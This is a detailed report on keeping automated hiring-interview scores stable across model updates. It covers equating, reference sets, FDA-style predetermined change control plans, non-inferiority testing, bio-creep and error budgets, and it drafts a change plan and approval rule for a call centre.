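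Scoring engines can help keep a score scale stable or disturb it. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated ETS's essay-scoring engine as a check on score stability in the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. A hiring company could similarly keep running an old version for comparison until the provider retires it. But the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that improvements to engines may make scores less comparable over time. The evidence for this comes from simulations, and the Center wants real data.

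The most widely used thresholds for automated scoring come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who intended their guidelines to remain useful as scoring systems change. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014) explain in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* that a machine used in high-stakes testing should agree with a human rater at .70 or better, and that this agreement should be no more than .10 below the agreement between two human raters. The average machine score should be within .15 standard deviations of the average human score.

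The .70 figure is a convention. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the idea that the model should account for about half the variance in scores. The paper also describes a test item on which the engine met the usual standards but predicted the human raters' underlying judgement poorly. For interviews, it is probably more useful to compare the machine's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with each other. If two trained raters agree at only .60, a machine that agrees with each of them at .55 is doing well, even though it falls short of .70.

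A difference of 0.15 standard deviations is too large for an employer that hires only the top scorers, because a small shift in scores greatly changes how many applicants pass a high cutoff. With a cutoff half a standard deviation above the mean, 31 per cent of applicants pass. An update that raises every score by 0.2 standard deviations increases this to 38 per cent, or by nearly a quarter. At the call centre's higher cutoff, which 7.5 per cent normally pass, a rise of only 0.15 standard deviations increases the number of offers from 150 to about 197, or by nearly a third. The company would notice the extra offers, but a manager might well attribute them to a good year for applicants.

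### Using a reference set

A reference set serves the purposes of both anchor items and trend scoring. When the average score rises in a new quarter, the company can rescore the old applications in the set to see how much of the rise comes from a change in scoring rather than from better applicants.

For the call centre, the set might contain 200 past interviews. It should keep the audio, so that the test also covers any new transcription tool. It should include rejected applicants as well as hires, and a range of accents. Two trained people should rate every answer once, so that the company can compare each version with a fixed human standard as well as with the previous version. Engineers must not use the set for training or for choosing prompts. If the company replaces some interview questions, the recordings will contain no answers to the new ones, so it needs to keep several old questions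 as ordinary anchor items.

Including extra interviews near the cutoff makes sense, but the set then no longer resembles the applicant pool, so the company has to weight the results accordingly. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn against analysing a deliberately balanced set as though it were a simple random sample.

Small sets can be enough to detect large shifts. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays marked by both versions gave at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. The company should therefore choose a set large enough to detect the smallest shift it cares about.

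Zhang and Yang propose a sensible order for examining the results, based on an audit of about 200 model calls. The employer first checks whether the new version still separates strong from weak work. If more than half its scores fall on one value, the employer shouldn't use it. The employer then compares the two versions' rankings. Because each version's scores vary between runs, it checks whether the old and new versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself. If so, no adjustment of the scale will restore the old order, and the employer has to keep the old version or rescore everyone with the new one. If only the level of the scores has moved, the employer can recalibrate the scale. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing part of their data, and nobody has tested them on hiring.

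The simplest useful recalibration is linear equating, which matches the mean and the spread:

score on A's scale = mean of A + (SD of A ÷ SD of B) × (score from B − mean of B).

Suppose that, after weighting, version A gives the reference set a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 10, and version B gives it 58 and 12. A 70 from B corresponds to 66 on A's scale. If the company left B's cutoff at 70, the pass rate would rise from 8 to 16 per cent. To keep the old standard, it would have to raise the cutoff to about 75. An employer that hires the 150 highest scorers doesn't need this adjustment if all applicants were scored by the same version, because the adjustment wouldn't change their order.

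More elaborate adjustments may do worse than simple ones. In Sunkavalli's test, the typical error against human marks fell from 191 points to 160 after a simple shift based on 100 essays, and to 154 with linear equating. Matching the whole distribution of scores reduced it only to 178, because the method fitted chance features of the sample.

### What equating leaves unrepaired

Equating changes the score scale but not how each version ranks applicants. Suppose two versions have the same average and spread, correlate at .90, and each pass the top half of applicants. There is nothing left to equate, but about 14 per cent of the people who pass one version would fail the other. For normally distributed scores, this share is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the versions.

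The two versions disagree on a larger share of the selected applicants when fewer people pass. If each version picks 150 of 2,000 applicants, about 50 of the people on one list are missing from the other. Part of this disagreement may be random variation between runs. In Zhang and Yang's comparison of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, 37 per cent of the top 30 per cent of proposals changed, but the update accounted for only about 12 percentage points of that. The company should average several runs to reduce the random part before it decides whether the new version is responsible for the disagreement.

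A single adjustment cannot always correct the score scale. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so any single shift that corrected one group would have made the other worse. Pass rates can also differ when average scores match. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers rated 61 per cent of a set of work-related responses acceptable. A simple model based on word frequencies gave almost the same average rating but accepted only 44 per cent. Language models applying the same cutoff accepted between 3 and 98 per cent.

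Errors at the cutoff can also remain common after calibration. One of Sunkavalli's harshest models wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays at a pass mark of 600. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. The correction was worth making, but the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays, so its scores alone shouldn't determine who passes. Texas sends doubtful answers in its school tests to human scorers, as the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* describes.

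### Retests and mixed groups of applicants

Under Section 12 of the Uniform Guidelines, employers should offer a reasonable opportunity for retesting, so some applicants will be scored by two versions. Suppose an applicant scores 66 under version A in March and 73 under version C in September. If version C gives her March recording a 71, five of the seven points come from the change in software, and the other two may come from practice or chance. A company that compared only the 66 and the 73 could conclude that she had improved by seven points.

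The rescoring also shows that she would have passed in March under C. That doesn't make the March decision improper, provided A scored everyone competing for those jobs, but it weakens the case for making rejected applicants wait six months to reapply. A company could reasonably waive the wait for people near the cutoff whenever a new version changes many decisions.

People who retake a test can also distort the equating. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a publication list from an educational measurement council, includes a study of this in a licensing exam. The conversion between forms was essentially the same for first-time candidates and for repeaters as a whole, but it differed substantially among repeaters depending on which form they had taken before. An employer that compares versions on live applicants should therefore look at returning applicants separately and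 note which version they took before.

When an update arrives partway through a hiring round, the company should rescore everyone with one version before making offers, in line with section 5E. If some recordings are gone, it can convert the scores with the linear formula, but the converted scores are only approximate for individuals. With a correlation of .90 and a standard deviation of 10 points, about a third of applicants would have an A score and a converted B score more than 4.5 points apart, so a 71 from one version and a 69 from the other are effectively tied. In a quarter with 500 applicants, about 75 would score between 65 and 75, few enough for two trained recruiters to listen to their answers and decide.

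## Writing permitted changes down in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI

An employer can test each new version carefully and still mislead itself if it sets the passing standard after seeing the results. To guard against this, it can write a change plan before deployment that lists the updates it may make and the tests each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, has been reviewing such plans for several years, and employers can borrow much from them.

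### From a 2019 proposal to the current guidance

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and high-risk devices generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer generally has to file a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

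This works well enough for a hip implant, but a manufacturer that retrained its software every quarter might have to file four times a year, and could reasonably decide to leave a known weakness unfixed. Manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes.

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing that manufacturers describe their planned changes, and how they would test them, in the original submission. The agency would review the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer could then make those changes without a new submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington. Congress explicitly authorised such plans on 29 December 2022, when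 it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Section 515C, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, sets two conditions for a plan submitted with a 510(k). The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and after them it must remain substantially equivalent to the older device it is compared with. The first condition prevents a manufacturer from getting a weak product authorised on the promise of later improvements. The section also requires that when a manufacturer claims a later device is equivalent to one with a plan, the comparison must be with the version the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a new product could be compared with a version the agency had never examined.

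The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It replaced this with a new version under the same title (2025) in August 2025, which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current in June 2026. The new version keeps the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency's priorities for 2026 include finalising another document on change plans, presumably its 2024 draft for devices in general.

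### What a plan contains

Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the December 2024 text, gives the detail of each part.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to "improve accuracy" would be too vague. One of the guidance's invented examples is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the software detects) within a stated margin of the original's. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether a person or the software makes them, and whether every hospital gets the same ones. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers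 limit how much these can change the software.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It starts with data management: where new cases will come from, who decides the correct answer for each, and how the manufacturer will keep the test cases away from the model's developers. If the manufacturer plans to reuse test cases, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from gradually learning about them. The protocol then identifies which parts of the model may change during retraining and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data.

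For performance evaluation, the manufacturer chooses its measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. An employer that compared each new version only with the previous one could approve a small loss each time without noticing the total. The protocol's last component, update procedures, covers how the manufacturer will release the new version, tell users about it and monitor it. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for going back to an earlier version.

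In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and then considers how the changes affect one another, which is easy to neglect. The call centre could test a new transcription tool with the old formula, and a refitted formula with the old tool, and find nothing wrong with either. But the engineers would have refitted the formula to ratings of the old tool's transcripts, and nobody would have tested it with the new tool before the two went live together.

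The guidance includes a sample table that links each planned change to its data, retraining method, tests and release procedure. Filling in such a table is a quick way to find any change that still has no test method.

### Changes outside the plan, and updates that fail

A plan can't change what a device is for. It also generally can't change the patients or conditions the device is sold for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge the safety of such changes in advance. Another example from the guidance, in Innolitics' transcript, is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary-care staff. The manufacturer may add new smartphones if their cameras meet the specification in the plan, but it may not switch to thermal cameras or offer the software directly to patients. Similarly, software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays can't start looking for collapsed lungs as well, even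 if it is just as accurate at both.

A permitted change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently than the plan specifies. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the way of establishing the right answer), so the change would need a new submission. The equivalent in hiring would be a call centre that planned to test its updates against supervisors' ratings but switched to sales figures when the ratings came in late.

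If an update misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. That exception is sensible, but a team under pressure to release will be tempted to look for such causes only when an update fails. The manufacturer can't just relax the criteria either, because a change to the plan generally needs FDA review. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

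Other countries are moving in the same direction. On 6 August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, finalised a document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical software. It includes the same three elements and limits changes to the software's original intended use (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The forum expects most revisions of a plan to need new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor ones without it.

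A plan is hardest to write when the base model belongs to another company, because the manufacturer can't list changes it doesn't know about. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an authorised plan doesn't permit unrestricted model replacement. The FDA took up the problem in a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026. According to Covington, the agency thinks the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever owns the model inside it. The FDA asked for comments on contracts and technical controls that would help manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for device manufacturers to cite with permission. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington expects that formal policy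 could take months or years. An employer that rents a language model can't wait that long, but it can already ask its supplier for contract terms that help it detect and respond to updates.

### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes this type of software as an aid to referral, whose output doctors use alongside other information. In 2024 the manufacturer, Imvaria, received authorisation for version 1, which used only the scan. It later developed version 2 under a change plan. This version added a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and combined the two models' outputs.

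*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Imvaria staff, describes a test of the update. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients from the study that had supported version 1, none of whom had contributed to training. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1, which meant ruling out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure.

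Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1. It correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. Sensitivity was therefore 3.6 points higher for version 2 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), and specificity was 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to 3.7). Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. The two versions gave different results for ten patients, so the update must have corrected eight errors and introduced two.

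The result suggests only that version 2 is probably no worse than version 1, since the improvement could easily be due to chance. The margin was also generous. Version 1 detected only 41 per cent of cases, so a true loss of just under 10 points, which would still count as non-inferior, would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients whom version 1 finds. But Imvaria set the margin in advance, and readers can see exactly how large a loss it allowed.

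Lung capacity measurements were missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so the software scored them with version 1 instead. This fallback would suit hiring well. An employer could use an earlier version to score applications that a new one can't process, provided it records which version scored each applicant and checks that the two versions' scales match.

It is not entirely clear from the public records which plan covered the update. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, the FDA authorised the plan with the original device in 2024. But the FDA's database has a separate entry for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", cleared on 7 November 2025, and in the clearance letter for that entry the FDA says it reviewed and cleared a plan. To avoid similar doubt about its own updates, an employer should put the plan's version number in the record of every release.

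### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), though published counts differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices for 2024 alone, or 17 per cent.

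These counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans date from 2024, only 15 are left for 2023 and 2025 together. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, of which the FDA had cleared 22 in 2025. The researchers may have counted devices differently. The FDA's records are also inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database didn't match the device's summary, and the researchers had to decide each case by hand.

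Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers were still unidentified. But some manufacturers may not need a plan. The FDA official Jessica Paulsen advises companies to use plans only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission (Al-Faruque, 2025, *PCCPs*).

Public disclosure is uneven. According to Eglovitch, 90 per cent of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined reported a list of modifications, 83 per cent a protocol, 74 per cent a way of notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. In the radiology review, public documents averaged 5 on an eight-point scale, with scores ranging from 0 to 8. None of the public summaries covered continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining, so an outsider can often learn what a manufacturer plans to change, but not how far performance would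 have to decline before it acted.

### A draft plan for the call centre

A one-page plan for the call centre might look like this. The numbers fit its 2,000 applicants and 150 hires a year, so another employer would need different numbers.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores decide who passes to become an agent at this call centre. Any other use needs a new study. |
| Permitted changes | Engineers may refit the formula once a quarter. Twice a year they may clarify the prompt's wording or install a new release of the same transcription tool. Each release contains one kind of change. |
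| Frozen elements | The six questions, the criteria for a good answer, the dated snapshot of the language model and the supervisors' rating form. The software never updates itself. |
| Data rules | Refits use only supervisors' twelve-month ratings. Nobody may use the 200 interviews in the reference set, or the 150 people in version A's study, to train a version or choose a prompt. |
| Tests | Score the reference set, the past year's applicants and the people in A's study with the new version, the current version and version A. |
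| Thresholds | At most 22 of the current version's 150 picks may change after a refit, or 36 after any other update. Scores must correlate at least .90 with A's. The 95 per cent interval for the change in r since A must rule out a loss of .10 or more. |
| Group check | If any group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's, the update waits for a review. |
| Cutoff | It moves only to keep the standard that 70 represented under version A. |
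| Failed tests | The reviewer records the failure and the update stays out. A retest requires a written explanation of what went wrong. Nobody may change a threshold while an update is waiting. |
| Rollback | The previous version stays ready to run. The company returns to it if ratings go missing, or if fewer than 6 or more than 25 of the first 200 applicants pass. It then rescores everyone affected. |
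| Notice | Recruiters receive a release note with the test results two weeks ahead. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change. Applicants learn that software scores their answers and that the company updates it. |
| Approval | A psychologist outside the engineering team signs the plan and each release. |

If scores follow a bell curve, the limits on changed picks correspond to correlations of about .98 and .95 between the new and current scores. The minimum correlation of .90 with version A prevents a series of small changes from adding up to too large a change.

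The company would like a margin tighter than .10, but version A's study is too small to support one. If a new version predicts as well as A and its scores correlate .90 with A's, it would pass this test with 150 people about four times in five. A version whose true r had dropped to .20 would pass about one time in forty. With a margin of .05, the equally good version would fail about seven times in ten. The test also becomes weaker with each release that reuses the same 150 people.

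The permitted changes don't include a new base model, because that needs a new validation. If the provider withdraws the current snapshot, the company can't roll back to any earlier version that used it. The company then needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the vendor, and the obvious one is for trained recruiters to rate the recordings. At half an hour each, 500 applicants a quarter would take about 250 hours, or roughly half of one recruiter's time. That workload is tolerable for a few months while the company validates a replacement.

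The plan's other weakness is that it mainly tests whether a new version scores answers like version A. Fibresolve's developers could add a new model because they could check its accuracy directly. If the call centre's engineers found a much better way to score answers, the new scores would probably correlate below .90 with A's, so the plan would not permit the change. The company would have to run a separate study before adopting the better version.

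### What hiring lacks

The largest difference between devices and hiring is in the outcome data available. For the Fibresolve test, a panel of specialists had already diagnosed every patient, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of them. The developers could score version 2 against those diagnoses in an afternoon, for the patients version 1 had cleared as well as those it had flagged. The call centre has to wait a year for its ratings and gets them only for the people it hires.

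Medical diagnoses are less certain than this comparison suggests. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite studies in which even experts agreed only moderately when they diagnosed the disease without surgery. Patients who have surgery may also differ from those who don't, much as hires differ from rejected applicants. But doctors broadly agree on what they are trying to detect, while managers may disagree on whether a good agent is one who ends calls quickly or one whose customers don't call back. Managers also have no equivalent of a tissue sample to check a supervisor's rating against.

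A plan also spares device manufacturers a new submission for each change, in return for accepting limits on those changes. A US employer can usually update its model whenever it likes, so a plan only restricts it. EU law is closer to the FDA's approach, because changes that a provider planned in its original assessment don't trigger a new one. Colorado's 2024 act contained a similar provision. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about planned changes. The FDA's guidance is a useful model for filling that gap.

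For other employers, the main benefit is better evidence. A threshold written down before a complaint is more convincing in court than one the company's lawyer explains afterward. But the written plan can hurt the company if it releases a version that failed to meet the threshold. Some lawyers will advise against writing thresholds down, and an employer that doubts it will follow its plan should probably take that advice. An employer that intends to follow its plan has more to gain from writing it down, because otherwise it will have to explain each update from memory.

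Manufacturers must report certain harmful events to the FDA, while employers generally don't have to tell a regulator when a version of a model selects applicants poorly. This difference is smaller than it seems because, as *AEGIS* notes, a gradual decline in a model's performance is not a reportable event, so it can't be detected from the FDA's database of such events. Still, patients often learn eventually that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas when a model wrongly rejects a good applicant, usually neither the applicant nor the employer finds out.

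Someone also has to fill the regulator's role, and no candidate is perfect. An industrial psychologist on the company's staff knows the job and can review an update within days, but a manager who wants the update released can overrule them. An outside auditor is harder to overrule, though the company still pays the auditor. New York City already requires independent auditors to check hiring tools' selection rates, and they could also review change plans. Employers that use the same product could appoint a joint reviewer, and together they would have more power to make the vendor disclose its changes.

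Government approval is unlikely in the United States while the EEOC is withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines. Courts sometimes fill that role after a discrimination case, though few employers would choose to seek approval that way. In 2009, a federal judge found that New York City's firefighter exams had discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants, and the court then supervised the city's next exam.

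An outside psychologist could approve the plan once a year and receive the results of every failed test, while someone on staff approves individual releases. Routine refits wouldn't have to wait for the psychologist, who would still see whether the company had been quietly retesting a model until it passed.

Parts of this approach already exist in law, in the EU's rule on planned changes, and in personnel psychology, in SIOP's 2023 advice on documenting how an algorithm changes. An employer that follows SIOP's advice has already written much of the description of modifications. It would still have to add the pass marks and name the person who can refuse a release.

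## Approving a series of updates without a gradual loss of accuracy

The call centre's draft plan allows up to six updates a year, or thirty in five years. A test that works for one update can fail over a series that long. A loss of accuracy too small to matter in one update can recur with every release and add up, and each extra test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. Engineers who reuse the same test cases may also end up fitting the model to them.

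### Non-inferiority margins

In a non-inferiority test, like the one Fibresolve's update passed, the company approves a new version only if the data rule out that it is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) to lie above minus the margin. Under this rule, a version that is worse by exactly the margin passes about one time in forty.

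Suppose version B's correlation with job performance is .01 lower than version A's in the same 150 people, and the interval for the difference runs from −.08 to .06. B passes if the margin, the largest acceptable loss, is .10 and fails if it is .05. This test suits updates that a company wants for reasons other than accuracy, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost and simpler implementation as examples.

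It is easy to make the mistake of approving any update that is not significantly worse, but this weaker rule makes approval easier when there is less data. With 38 people, and two versions whose scores correlate at .90, it would miss a fall in r from .30 to .20 about 70 per cent of the time. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a model that was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 groups of test cases. The weaker rule approved it in 99.7 per cent of trials, compared with 2.6 per cent for a non-inferiority test.

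Even a proper non-inferiority test permits small losses, and these can add up if the company compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose the margin is .02 and each of five updates loses the full margin. r then falls from .30 to .20, and the call centre makes about eleven fewer good hires a year, or about two for each update. If the company compares every version with A instead, the same margin keeps r from falling below .28.

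### Bio-creep in simulated approvals

Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where the decline can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In their simulation, a manufacturer proposes a new model at each time point, and an automatic policy uses new cases with known diagnoses to decide whether to approve it. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than .05 in either sensitivity or specificity and improves at least one of them.

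The simulations compared six policies. In one simulation the proposed models slowly got worse, each losing .025 on one measure while gaining half as much on the other. In another, they improved for 15 time points and then alternately declined and improved.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rises and falls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | .79 | .70 | No bad updates, and no good ones |
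| Approve everything | Not reported | .71 | None |
| Compare with the last approved version | .72 | .80 | None |
| Compare with the first version | .78 | .75 | None over a series |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | .78 | .80 | At most 0.2 bad approvals expected in a fixed window of time |
| The same, but proven improvements earn back some of the budget | .78 | .80 | A limit on bad approvals relative to proven improvements |

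Comparing each update only with the last version led to bio-creep. That policy approved about nine updates during the steady decline, and specificity fell as far as sensitivity did. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but once the models had become much better than the first version, the policy accepted worse ones again. By the end, about half of the improvement had disappeared. An employer therefore needs to compare each new version with both the original and the best version since.

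The two policies with error budgets did well in both simulations, but they were slow to approve improvements. When the manufacturer retrained its model on more and more data, average sensitivity over the whole period was .83 under either policy and .92 when every update was approved. By the end, sensitivity had reached about .95 under all the policies that allowed updates, so the two policies had mostly delayed the improvements.

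The guarantees also depend on a stable population. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, the policy of comparing each update with every approved version ended at a sensitivity of .63, against .77 for never updating. An employer whose applicants have started to rehearse with AI tools could face a similar problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their two policies with error budgets could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

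Feng later tried to relax the assumption of a stable population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that uses incoming results to adjust how readily it approves updates. The policy can also withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty, when no version seems good enough. For the call centre, this would mean passing the applicant to a recruiter.

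In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) kept the original model and adjusted its predictions as outcomes arrived. They proved that the average error would exceed the original model's by no more than a set amount, however the population changed. The proof requires that the procedure can always return to the original model. They tested the method on about 108,000 hospital admissions, measuring how often a model ranked a random patient with lung disease above a random patient without it. This figure rose from .904 to .907 when they adjusted only the original model's predictions, and to .925 when they combined the original with a regularly refitted model.

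This guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so the adjusted model can be worse than the original for a while, or for one group of patients. It also requires an outcome for every prediction, which the call centre doesn't have. An employer can still adopt the practice of keeping the original version ready to replace the adjusted one.

### Repeated chances and error budgets

Suppose the company proposes ten updates that are no better than the current version, and approves any that scores significantly higher at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − .95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. For thirty updates it is 79 per cent. Tests on the same people are not independent, which usually lowers these figures but doesn't remove the risk.

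An error budget limits the chance of ever approving a bad version. The company sets the limit, say 5 per cent, and divides it among its planned tests. With ten tests, each can have 0.5 per cent, and a version passes only if the evidence meets that stricter level. The overall chance of approving a bad version is then no more than 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent.

A company that doesn't know how many updates it will make needs shares that keep shrinking. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, used the formula

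share of test k = 6 × total budget / (π²k²).

If the total is 5 per cent, the first test gets 3.04 per cent, the second 0.76, the third 0.34 and the tenth 0.03. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests follow.

The drawback is that good updates are also less likely to pass. Suppose the call centre uses this formula with a margin of .10, tests on the 150 people from version A's study, and proposes versions that predict as well as A and correlate .90 with it. The first would pass about 84 per cent of the time, the second 68 per cent, the fourth about half the time and the tenth 29 per cent.

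The company doesn't have to divide the 5 per cent error budget when one version must pass several tests. If version B has to be non-inferior to both A and the current version, each test can use the full 5 per cent, because a bad version would be approved only if it passed the test it should fail. But if engineers submit several versions and the company may approve any that passes, it has to divide the budget among them. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 slightly harmful versions without dividing the budget, at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing it reduced this to 3.0 per cent.

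### When versions start to fit the test data

Error budgets assume that engineers don't shape new versions around earlier test results. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who did. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, and the researchers tested each on the same 100 cases at the 10 per cent significance level. After each approval, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction.

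At least one harmful change passed in 75 per cent of the simulations. By the last test, the results indicated that the model ranked cases better than the original by at least .02, but it had become worse by .025 on average. The developer saw only whether each change had passed, never a score.

Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a version copies the correct decision for every stored test case and gets everything else wrong, but would still pass every time. The call centre's engineers are unlikely to do this deliberately, but they could cause a milder form of the same problem by keeping whichever prompt wording happened to suit the 150 people in the test.

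The most reliable remedy is to test every update on new data. Sun and colleagues did this with simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Their AI systems analysed drug studies and product experiments, with a target of wrongly declaring success at most 5 per cent of the time. These checks kept the error rates at or below 4.5 per cent, compared with rates that reached 9.8 and 18.3 per cent without them. An employer can't create test data this way, because it can't simulate how well an invented applicant would have handled angry customers.

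The other remedy is to limit what developers learn from each test and correct for what they do learn. If they learn only whether each version passed, ten tests can produce at most 1,023 different histories of proposals and results, and the error budget has to cover all of them. Dividing the budget equally among them would leave almost nothing for each test, so Feng and colleagues recycled it by moving a version's share to later tests when that version passes. This is safe because a correct approval uses none of the budget, and a wrong one already counts as the error that the budget limits. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average, and the recycling methods approved 4.5 to 5.5.

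Developers can also choose an update using one set of data and test it on another. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the practice of accepting any update that raises the score on validation data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5 to 25.6 per cent of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on fresh data. These false improvements made up 38 to 64 per cent of accepted updates with a validation gain of half a percentage point or less, but at most 4 per cent of those with a gain above two points.

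Sunaryono's alternative splits the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them, tests it on the third, and then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This cut false improvements to 1.7 per cent or less of accepted updates. However, it typically used 1,800 cases with known outcomes, equivalent to twelve years of hiring at the call centre.

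### An approval rule for the call centre

The draft plan tests every release on the 150 people from version A's study. If thirty releases in five years were each bad enough to have only a one-in-forty chance of passing, there would be about a 53 per cent chance that at least one got through, assuming independent tests. It would be better to rely on comparisons of scores for most releases and save the job ratings for one test a year:

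1. Engineers submit one finished version for each release and never work with the data from the 150 people.
2. Every release must stay within the plan's limits on changed picks, and its scores must correlate at least .90 with A's.
3. Once a year, the outside psychologist compares the proposed version with A on the 150 people. It passes only if a 98 per cent interval for the change in r rules out a loss of .10 or more.
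4. Engineers learn only whether the version passed, so the release notes leave out the figures from this test. A revised version has to wait for the next yearly test.
5. If the version fails, the company returns to the last version that passed a yearly test, or to A if none has.
6. After five yearly tests, the company stops using these 150 people to approve updates.

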